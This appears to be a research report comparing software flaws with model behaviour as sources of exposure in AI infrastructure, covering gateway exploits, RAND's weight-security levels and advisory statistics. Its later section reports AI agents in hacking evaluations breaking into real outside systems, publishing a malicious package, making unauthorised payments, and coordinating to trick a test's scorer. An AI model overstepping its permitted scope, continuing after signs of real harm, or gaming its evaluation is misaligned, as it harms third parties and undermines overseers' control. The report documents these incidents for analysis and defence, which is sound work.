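The catalogue misses many attacks. At most five of the entries in the table date from the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products over the same period. CISA also adds flaws after a delay. It listed the LiteLLM database flaw 12 days after Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it.

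Malicious releases can appear in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue if they have a CVE identifier. One entry covers the harmful code that attackers put into the Trivy scanner, according to Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. The catalogue never lists default keys on individual gateways.

### The cases by source of exposure

The table groups the documented attacks by the five sources of exposure. It leaves out the Ollama memory flaw because no source describes an attack that used it.

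| Case | Source of exposure | How sure the assignment is |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway investigated by Microsoft | Known unpatched flaw | Fairly sure. The evidence fits two known flaws, but the attackers could have had a key. |
| Kestra server investigated by Microsoft | Known unpatched flaw or unfixed flaw | Fairly sure about the flaw, unsure whether a fix existed at the time |
| RAGFlow server investigated by Microsoft | Unknown | Microsoft does not tie the break-in to any flaw. |
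| Miners installed through the LiteLLM command flaw on Wiz's honeypots | Known unpatched flaw | Very sure |
| Use of the default key on Wiz's LiteLLM honeypots | Insecure setup | Very sure |
| Commands run through agents on Wiz's honeypots | Model behaviour | Fairly sure. Wiz inferred the prompts. |
| Ollama servers with traces of unauthorised use | Insecure setup | Fairly sure. The traces are indirect. |
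| Resale of access to exposed models | Insecure setup | Fairly sure. The campaign looked for services without access controls. |
| Scan that confirmed the PraisonAI flaw | Unfixed flaw | Fairly sure. PyPI had no fixed version, and the scanner went no further. |
| LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 | Malicious release | Very sure |

Counting the rows isn't informative, because one covers a single gateway and another covers thousands of Ollama servers. Several cases also have more than one cause. For example, the agents on Wiz's honeypots accepted prompts from strangers, so requiring a login would have stopped those attacks without any change to the model.

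Insecure setup may account for as many break-ins as missing patches do, since an attacker with a default key doesn't need to find a software flaw. If every operator in Wiz's scan had installed the newest LiteLLM without changing any settings, many of the 294 gateways would probably have stayed open.

Software flaws can still expose more servers at once than weak keys can, because they also affect operators who chose a strong key. If a third of the 3,074 gateways ran a version with a flaw that attackers could exploit without logging in, about 1,025 would be exposed, three and a half times as many as the 294. Wiz says only that it confirmed the MCP login flaw on "hundreds" of public gateways, so it is unclear which problem affected more of them. Wiz discovered the flaw itself, so some of those operators may have had no fix to install when it checked.

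A server's setup also affects how much harm a flaw can do. In all three of Microsoft's cases, the operator had exposed the software to the whole internet. The code-execution flaw that Wiz found in LiteLLM requires an administrator's login, but if a gateway still uses a default key, anyone who knows that key can meet the requirement.

### Why honeypots mostly attract opportunists

The attackers who find honeypots are mostly scanning large parts of the internet for any machine that responds. They want things that many machines can provide, such as keys, processing power or a base for attacks on others. An attacker who wants a particular company's customer records has no reason to visit a honeypot, because there is no real company behind it.

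Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, places its decoys with several cloud providers and in several regions. The same activity reaching all of them is probably broad scanning, according to its *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoys drew thousands of attack attempts and that some attackers used them to attack third parties.

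The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its AI honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*. Most were reconnaissance, or attempts to find out what was there. One automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so the total doesn't measure how many attackers there were or how many would have done damage.

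Honeypots provide good evidence that opportunists attack open AI servers, but little evidence of how often skilled attackers go after particular companies. A targeted attacker may log in with an employee's stolen password or reach a model server from another machine inside the company, and an isolated honeypot would record neither. Targeted attackers also have a reason to avoid using a valuable unpublished flaw on machines that might belong to researchers.

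### Measures that would have stopped most of these attacks

If only employees use a gateway, the company can keep it off the public internet by putting it on a private network or behind a VPN. This would have blocked the likely route into all three victims Microsoft described, and it protects open Ollama servers and gateways with default keys. A company that has to accept outside requests can still keep its administration pages and MCP functions private, but this protection is only partial, because outsiders could trigger the LiteLLM database flaw through ordinary requests to a model.

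Operators should require real authentication, replace example keys and give each user a separate account. Wiz advises treating any AI service that is on the internet without a login as already compromised. A login doesn't help when the login itself is flawed, as with Starlette, Kestra and LiteLLM's MCP functions. According to FireCompass, most of the flaws CISA added in the first week of September were failures of authentication or access control.

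In October, the security company Check Point described two LiteLLM flaws that let any account holder, even one with few rights, take over the gateway. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that version 1.83.9 fixes both. Check Point recommends removing unneeded accounts and testing whether the limits on restricted users work.

Microsoft recommends giving each team a separate virtual key with a spending limit, which reduces the damage if one virtual key leaks. But LiteLLM enforces those limits itself, so they don't restrict a thief who has copied the underlying provider key and uses it from another machine. A company using LiteLLM therefore also needs a spending limit on its account with each provider.

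Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of in the gateway's environment settings, where the LiteLLM attackers looked first. This protection is incomplete because the gateway has to retrieve a key to use it, and an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to retrieve it too. The database account should have access only to the data the gateway needs.

Operators should install fixes quickly. LiteLLM 1.84.0 and later versions fix the database flaw, the command flaw, the MCP login flaw and the two flaws Check Point reported. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises operators to confirm that no other program pins an older version. Starlette needs a separate update. Quick updates would not have stopped the two malicious LiteLLM releases.

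Restricting outgoing connections also helps. A gateway normally needs to contact only its model providers and a few internal services. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attackers downloaded mining software and sent stolen keys to their own servers. A strict list of permitted destinations could have blocked both.

After a break-in, a company should cancel the old keys at once but enter new ones only after rebuilding the server. On the altered RAGFlow server, an administrator who entered new keys before rebuilding it would have sent them to the attackers.

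## Whether these flaws lead to stolen model weights

The intruders described so far mostly took access keys and computing power. Stolen weights would be a more lasting loss, because a provider can cancel a stolen key but not a copied model. A thief with the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

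### Where the weights are

A model's weights are files, which take up terabytes for the largest models. The owner keeps them in storage, and every machine that serves the model loads a copy onto its disk and into the memory of its graphics processors. RAND lists other copies that accumulate, such as backups, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that researchers never deleted. A security team may not know these copies exist.

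Serving a model puts its weights in more places than training does. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling how a model is laid out in graphics memory, points out that companies serve models from rented processors, shared data centres and sites in many countries. The weights also stay the same across millions of requests, which makes serving a high-risk phase but also makes software protection more practical.

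A gateway holds keys but no model weights, so someone who breaks into one cannot copy a commercial provider's model from there, even by combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. None of the three systems in Microsoft's investigation was a model server. Of the AI programs in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, GPUStack is the most likely to have weights on the same machines, because it runs models itself.

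### Who has weights worth stealing

Companies that run a public open-weight model have no secret weights to lose, since anyone can download the same files. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a published model achieves nothing. An intruder on an open Ollama server may still read prompts, use the processors or tamper with the model.

Other companies train a public model further on their own data and keep the result private. A thief who copies one of these fine-tuned models gets the benefit of that extra training. These companies are probably the most exposed to the flaws described earlier, because many run the same public model servers as everyone else but have weights that outsiders can't download. There is little public evidence about them. RAND studied only frontier models, the most capable of their time, and a company that lost a fine-tuned model would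 have little reason to announce it.

Frontier developers have the most valuable weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open-weight ones. Thieves would also face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that encourages developers to deploy their models safely. Outsiders cannot see which package versions frontier developers run, but some of the software is the same. RAND describes Ray as a framework that many leading AI companies use.

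### Software flaws among RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They listed 38 routes that could help an attacker steal weights, from phishing and bribery to a military takeover. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

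The first route on the list is attacking software that has a known flaw and an available patch. RAND's examples come from outside AI. The first step in the breach of LastPass, a password manager, was exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Flaws in machine-learning software are a separate route to stealing weights. RAND expects this software to be more vulnerable than other infrastructure because it is new, its developers work quickly, and it relies on unaudited components. The examples include flaws in TorchServe and transformers, and four critical flaws in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, in January 2024 alone. Another example, LeftoverLocals, was disclosed the same month. It let one program read another program's data from graphics memory, and RAND noted that this data might include weights.

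RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* also scores how likely each route is to work for five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. The table lists ten of the 38 routes and matches them to the sources of exposure from the first section, which RAND did not do.

| Route | Source of exposure | Amateur | Professional | Crime group or insider | State operation | Top-priority state operation |
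|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that have a patch | Known unpatched flaw | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | Unfixed flaw | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Single flaws that the maintainers don't know about | Unfixed flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | Known unpatched or unfixed flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate tampering with the machine-learning supply chain | Mostly malicious release | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
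| Configuration mistakes | Insecure setup | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts that cause code to run | Model behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | Often insecure setup | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving employees | None of the five | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing employees | None of the five | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs reach a score of 3 on only three of the 38 routes: exploiting flaws that already have patches, using exposed credentials and deceiving employees. An outdated package is therefore one of the few openings that an attacker with little money or skill could probably use. Well-funded attackers have more options. A state agency scores 5 on both patched flaws and flaws nobody has reported, so keeping every package current would still leave it with other routes that work about as well.

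RAND counts a route as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so these scores do not estimate how often attackers would steal them. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, and a frontier developer should have better security than that. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed more about ordinary routes, such as unpatched software, than about routes specific to AI.

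The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked several routes as likely to change very quickly, including flaws in machine-learning software. AI models have since become much better at finding flaws, as the backlogs at Valkey and Project Glasswing show, so the low scores for amateurs may now be out of date.

### The five security levels

RAND matched a security level to each class of attacker, numbered SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

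| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rule for software | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 | Moderately frequent updates | Access controls and, as far as practical, encryption |
| SL2 | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 | Frequent updates | Storage only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million, or an insider | Very frequent updates and an inventory of all software | A restricted interface that makes copying harder |
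| SL4 | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million | Only approved programs, with proof of how they were built | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and hardware that shields the weights during use |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion | Only software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |

RAND's security levels require more frequent updates up to SL3. From SL3 on, their software rules mainly aim to reduce the amount of software. SL3 requires any code that handles the weights to use as little outside code as possible, and only outside code that is well established and highly trusted. This rule would be hard to meet with an ordinary installation of a model server. vLLM 0.21.0, for example, has 69 direct dependencies.

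RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL3 and above, defenders must assume an attacker knows of an unpublished flaw or has inside access. If the layers work, one outdated package should not be enough to expose the weights. But strong protection on the main route does not help if a poorly guarded copy exists elsewhere.

The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds weights. Supporters considered this an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would hardly affect legitimate users, while opponents thought it ineffective and disruptive. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would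 probably require help from national security agencies.

### Updates since 2024

Later researchers have mostly worked on SL4 and SL5. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output to move from SL3 towards SL4. The aim is to make covertly copying the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first version of a detailed standard for data centres at the highest level. It is meant to be updated over time and to interfere as little as possible with AI developers' work.

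RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to the methods developers use to build better models. It lists 44 routes and five matching levels. Such knowledge is harder to guard than weights, because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation and a visitor can read it from a screen. Better patching would do little to prevent either. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow the measures recommended at the lower levels, since these are close to normal industry practice.

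The same month, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked security priorities based on the views of more than 20 experts. Protecting weights with confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data while a processor works on it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. In 2024, RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not yet ready for production use. Its place on the 2026 list suggests that the work was still far from finished.

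None of the ten top priorities is about installing updates. That may be because companies already know how to patch, whereas a tamper-resistant module still has to be designed. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that it could benefit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this commercial interest had influenced the results.

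### What developers say they protect against

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four of the protections under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It limits how much data can leave its systems, requires two people to authorise certain actions, controls which software runs on employees' computers, and has a formal process for approving changes. The ASL scale is separate from RAND's, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3.

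A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether an intruder came in through an old flaw, a stolen password or a malicious release. It suits frontier models well because, as RAND notes, their size makes copying easier to notice or prevent. It would be less effective for a company with a small fine-tuned model, which takes far less time to transfer.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the attackers its security standard is meant to stop, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. Because it covers only untargeted state programmes, it also leaves out a state that develops a new attack specifically for Anthropic. Outdated software with a published exploit falls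 within the standard, because broad, untargeted attackers look for such software.

These commitments have since become less firm. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February, describing it as a voluntary framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it could otherwise fall behind. GovAI cites one of RAND's security levels as an example of a protection this change affects.

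The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July begins with recommendations for the whole industry and provides for regular risk reports, with rules on redactions and outside review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on the security of its model weights. Such reports let outsiders compare the company's plans with its actions, although the company has the most reason to keep secret the details that are most useful for judging its patching.

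The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to protect weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, places frontier companies at roughly SL3, a security level not meant to stop state attackers. This is an outside judgement that does not rest on an audit.

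### Known leaks and thefts

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model had already leaked, and possibly a second, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access to the model. In both cases the developer had deliberately shared the weights and someone then passed them on, so no software flaw was necessary.

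The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak by an authorised recipient does not count as theft. Patching cannot prevent such a leak, because the recipient is allowed to have the files.

Several known cases involved insiders accused of taking secrets other than weights. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction in August 2026. The judge dropped the espionage charges but upheld the theft conviction, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October, prosecutors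 charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a device in an executive conference room to record confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. That case is still an allegation.

Outsiders have also gained access to companies' systems without taking weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. It also describes an unauthorised group that used Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to cover the same incident. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody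 took weights or customer data, so the group could no longer use the model once Anthropic closed the route.

The closest public case to weight theft through software flaws is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and store models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system got in through two weaknesses in the company's own dataset processing, collected credentials, and then reached several internal clusters. It also gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face reported no theft of weights, but in July it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The disclosure does not attribute the weaknesses to an outdated package.

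A developer can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. US agencies warned in September that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND had scored distillation at no more than 3, even for the most capable states, which now looks low. Distillation uses the model's normal interface, so updating the software behind that interface would not prevent it.

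### Weighing the lack of a known case

No public account of stolen or leaked weights identifies an outdated dependency as the way in. This is some evidence that opportunists who break into AI servers are not usually looking for models. But honeypots reveal little about attackers who want a particular company's model, and exposed Ollama servers typically run models that anyone can download.

The absence of public cases is even weaker evidence about states. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A leak on a public network is much easier to detect than a copy that a thief uses privately, so authorised recipients probably look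 like a larger share of the problem than they are.

Companies may also have no duty to tell the public about a theft of weights, because breach-reporting laws mostly concern personal data, which such a theft need not involve. Even a company that announced a theft might not know how the intruder got in. Microsoft, for example, had access to the RAGFlow server but could not determine which flaw, if any, the attackers had used.

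The case for worrying about outdated software rests on expert judgement and on comparable attacks elsewhere, such as the LastPass breach. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance, ahead of every technical protection for weights. Reports of intrusions that stopped short of the weights would be especially useful because they could show how often attackers had used an old flaw to get close.

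## Software flaws and model behaviour compared

AI agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which it was running in an internal test of their hacking ability. They got in through stolen credentials and flaws in code, so the case could be counted under either software or model behaviour. Which of the two accounts for more real exposure depends heavily on what one counts, and security advisories are the easiest thing to count.

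### What 295 security advisories describe

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "vllm" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, they excluded 33 packages that had little to do with language models, which left 260 advisories. They drew 100 of these at random to examine by hand.

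Most advisories name the type of coding mistake, using a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration. The most common type among the 295 was code injection, with 24 cases. Command injection and the unsafe unpacking of outside data, the mistake behind ShadowMQ, had 22 each. The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

The method partly accounts for that result, because whoever files an advisory chooses from an existing list, and a new kind of mistake would probably be filed under the closest existing one. The researchers' reading of the 100 advisories is a partial check on this, and they found no new kinds of mistake.

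Two of the researchers separately labelled those 100 advisories using a list of ten risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software-security organisation. An advisory could have several labels.

| Label | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model with too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
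| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the operator's wishes | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of confidential data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Use of the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or stored data | 7 |
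| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system stores text for searching | 1 |

The column adds up to 136 because 37 advisories have more than one label. Two of OWASP's categories, misinformation and the leaking of a system's hidden instructions, did not come up.

The researchers measured how well their labels matched before they settled their differences, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Both scores correct for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, but kappa drops sharply when a label is rare. If both researchers gave a label to 6 of 100 advisories, both withheld it from 90, and they split over the other 4 so that each used it 8 times, kappa would be 0.73 and AC1 would be 0.95.

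```
observed agreement                         = 0.96
chance agreement for kappa = 0.08² + 0.92²     = 0.853
chance agreement for AC1   = 2 × 0.08 × 0.92   = 0.147

kappa = (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.73
AC1   = (0.96 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.95
```

These scores are close to the real ones. In this example the researchers agree on 96% of advisories, but both gave the label to only 6 of the 10 advisories that either one labelled. The labels are therefore reasonably reliable, though a different pair of researchers would get somewhat different percentages.

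Because the sample covers only 100 of the 260 advisories, the share for supply chain could be about eight percentage points higher or lower in the full set. Supply chain is clearly the most common label, but the order of excessive agency and prompt injection could easily be reversed.

### Why "supply chain" covers more than outdated packages

OWASP's category includes tampered models and training data as well as packages, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of problems that come from outdated dependencies. Shifat and colleagues also read the result as covering plugins, the software that coordinates models and tools, and the infrastructure around them.

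Among the advisories with this label, the most common mistakes were command injection (nine cases) and missing authentication (six). Either can exist in the newest version of a package. If an agent scaffold's latest release lets strangers run commands, the flaw belongs to the supply chain because other programs include the scaffold, even though users of that release are up to date.

The study did not look at installed versions, so its data cannot show which operators had updated. Its breakdown by registry has 296 entries, one more than the number of advisories, probably because one advisory covers two registries. Of these entries, 59 had no fix when the researchers collected the data. That is about 20%, close to the share that Shi and colleagues found for MCP servers.

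### The case that conventional flaws dominate

Three of the labels concern what a model does or what a program lets it do: prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report show how many advisories have at least one of these three labels.

```
18 + 12 + 20        labels in total                  = 50
− (10 + 10 + 8)     advisories with two of the three = 22
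+ 7                 advisories with all three        = 29
```

The other 71 advisories have none of these labels, and an attacker could probably use most of those flaws without manipulating a model. Even in the 29 labelled advisories, attacks often do their damage through an ordinary coding mistake. Prompt injection and excessive agency both appeared most often alongside command injection. As with the MCP servers that don't check their input, fixing the tool would stop the attack without any change to the model.

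In recorded attacks on exposed AI servers, human intruders mostly took keys and computing power, and they seldom needed the model's help. A single software flaw can also affect many operators at once, as one in Starlette did.

### The case against counting advisories

A security advisory names a faulty package. When an assistant obeys a hidden instruction in an email and sends out a customer list, there may be no such package, so nobody would file an advisory. Advisory counts are therefore biased towards conventional software flaws.

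GitHub's records also have no field to show that a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to work this out by reading. Two categories are missing from their sample, and they warn that this may be because people do not report such problems through advisories.

But the search also undercounted conventional flaws, because it found only advisories that mention an AI term. It would often have missed a flaw in a general web toolkit or image library, even if thousands of model servers used the package.

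A larger problem is that advisories list flaws that attackers could exploit, whether or not anyone does. Attackers exploit roughly one in a hundred disclosed flaws, so a 71 to 29 ratio among advisories could correspond to almost any ratio among actual break-ins. The best evidence against using the advisory count to compare software flaws with model behaviour is the 2026 incidents in which models themselves broke into other people's systems, because hardly any of them would appear in the count under model behaviour.

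### Incidents with models as the attackers

After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic searched its own test records. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, and in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

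OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often learned of them months later. The table covers Anthropic's four cases, the Australian Medicare breach and three others that involved OpenAI's models.

| Incident | Outcome | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name as the exercise's invented target | The model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of real data. | Open internet connection, basic weaknesses in the company's systems |
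| Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI registry | The model published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's systems. | Open internet connection, too much trust in a public registry |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. | Open internet connection, exposed credentials, poor input handling |
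| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. | Open internet connection |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | The models ran their own code on 41 production systems. | Previously unknown flaws, exposed credentials |
| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The agent read internal program files and settings. | A flaw that let strangers give the server instructions |
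| An OpenAI agent and an unnamed government website | The agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. | Access controls that the agent could bypass |
| An OpenAI model and a cryptocurrency wallet | The model made a payment without permission. | Wallet details left in public |

The figure of 41 systems comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack also involved far more agents than the others. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting their answers.

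Anthropic reported in July that its models had used only basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and functions open to anyone, and had found no complex flaws. OpenAI's models found new flaws, including one in the program that OpenAI used to fetch software packages for its closed test environment. Outdated software plays a small part in these accounts. The clearest example is in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which lists a recently published Linux flaw among those the agents used inside OpenAI's infrastructure. It is unclear whether OpenAI could already have installed a fix.

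*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal in the Medicare case held non-sensitive statistics and that there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to 19 June and reports that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security staff confirmed the flaw five days later.

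In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the training that should make a model act as its developers intend. By September, it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and pursuing the task recklessly even when it could do harm.

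When the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it kept attacking, though it more often acknowledged that real harm was possible. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the Mythos 5 incident.

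Anthropic's cases would have counted as insecure setup in a tally made in August, but by October they could reasonably have counted as model behaviour. OpenAI's verdict on the Hugging Face case was also mixed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, including through sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool.

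In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element of the attack and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

This makes the theft hard to assign to any one source of exposure. Hijacking an AI tool could mean feeding it instructions, which would be model behaviour, or taking over the account or software that controls it, which would be a conventional break-in. Sham interviews, which deceive people, fit none of the five sources. The case differs from the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI because humans chose the target and wanted the money, and no model was pursuing a task of its own.

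### Four ways of measuring

The answer changes with the measure, and the measures that give the firmest answers are also the ones most biased towards conventional software.

| Measure | What leads | How firmly | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | Flaws in code | Firmly, as a count of recorded flaws | Harm without a faulty package leaves no record. |
| Flaws exploited | Flaws in code | Firmly, but almost by definition | Lists of exploited flaws rarely have room for anything else. |
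| Incidents | Malicious releases and insecure setup, counted by victims | Weakly | No common definition, and developers decide what to publish about their models |
| Size of harm | Malicious releases, among cases with a clear cause | Weakly | Few cases have a published cost, and Binance is larger than all the others. |

Model behaviour can be listed in CISA's catalogue and VulnCheck's longer list only through a flaw in some product, so neither can show whether it causes more trouble than flaws in code.

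The largest figure for software incidents is the Australian police estimate that TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, broke into more than 1,000 organisations. The 4,209 open Ollama servers with traces of unauthorised use would exceed it if most of those traces are real. Far fewer published incidents involve models as the attackers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception, but such cases don't always involve breaking into a system.

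The published cases could be a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If there were 20,000 and each real intrusion had a different victim, more than 5% would have to be real intrusions to exceed TeamPCP's 1,000 organisations. Anthropic's experience suggests a much lower share. It searched about 481 million records, passed 9.2 million on for closer review, and found no cases of similar severity beyond the four. But OpenAI's records may be quite different, and an automated search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did.

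Reporting rules also differ. According to Fortune (2026), no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act may. The act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Companies breached by human attackers often have reasons to stay silent too, so both kinds of incident are undercounted by unknown amounts.

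The police put the cost of repairing TeamPCP's damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Apart from the Binance theft, no published figure for the model incidents comes close, and several had little known effect beyond the investigation they caused. The Binance loss is more than six times as large as any sum that "hundreds of millions" could describe. Ranking the two categories by financial loss is not worth much, because the result depends on how this one theft is classified. If all of it counted as model behaviour, that category would lead by a wide margin, but if it counted as deception or a conventional break-in, model behaviour would have almost no documented financial loss among these cases.

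None of these measures shows that outdated dependencies, in the strict sense, are the main security problem. TeamPCP's victims had installed new releases, and the open Ollama servers were at risk more from having no login than from missing updates.

### How open weaknesses and misbehaving models combine

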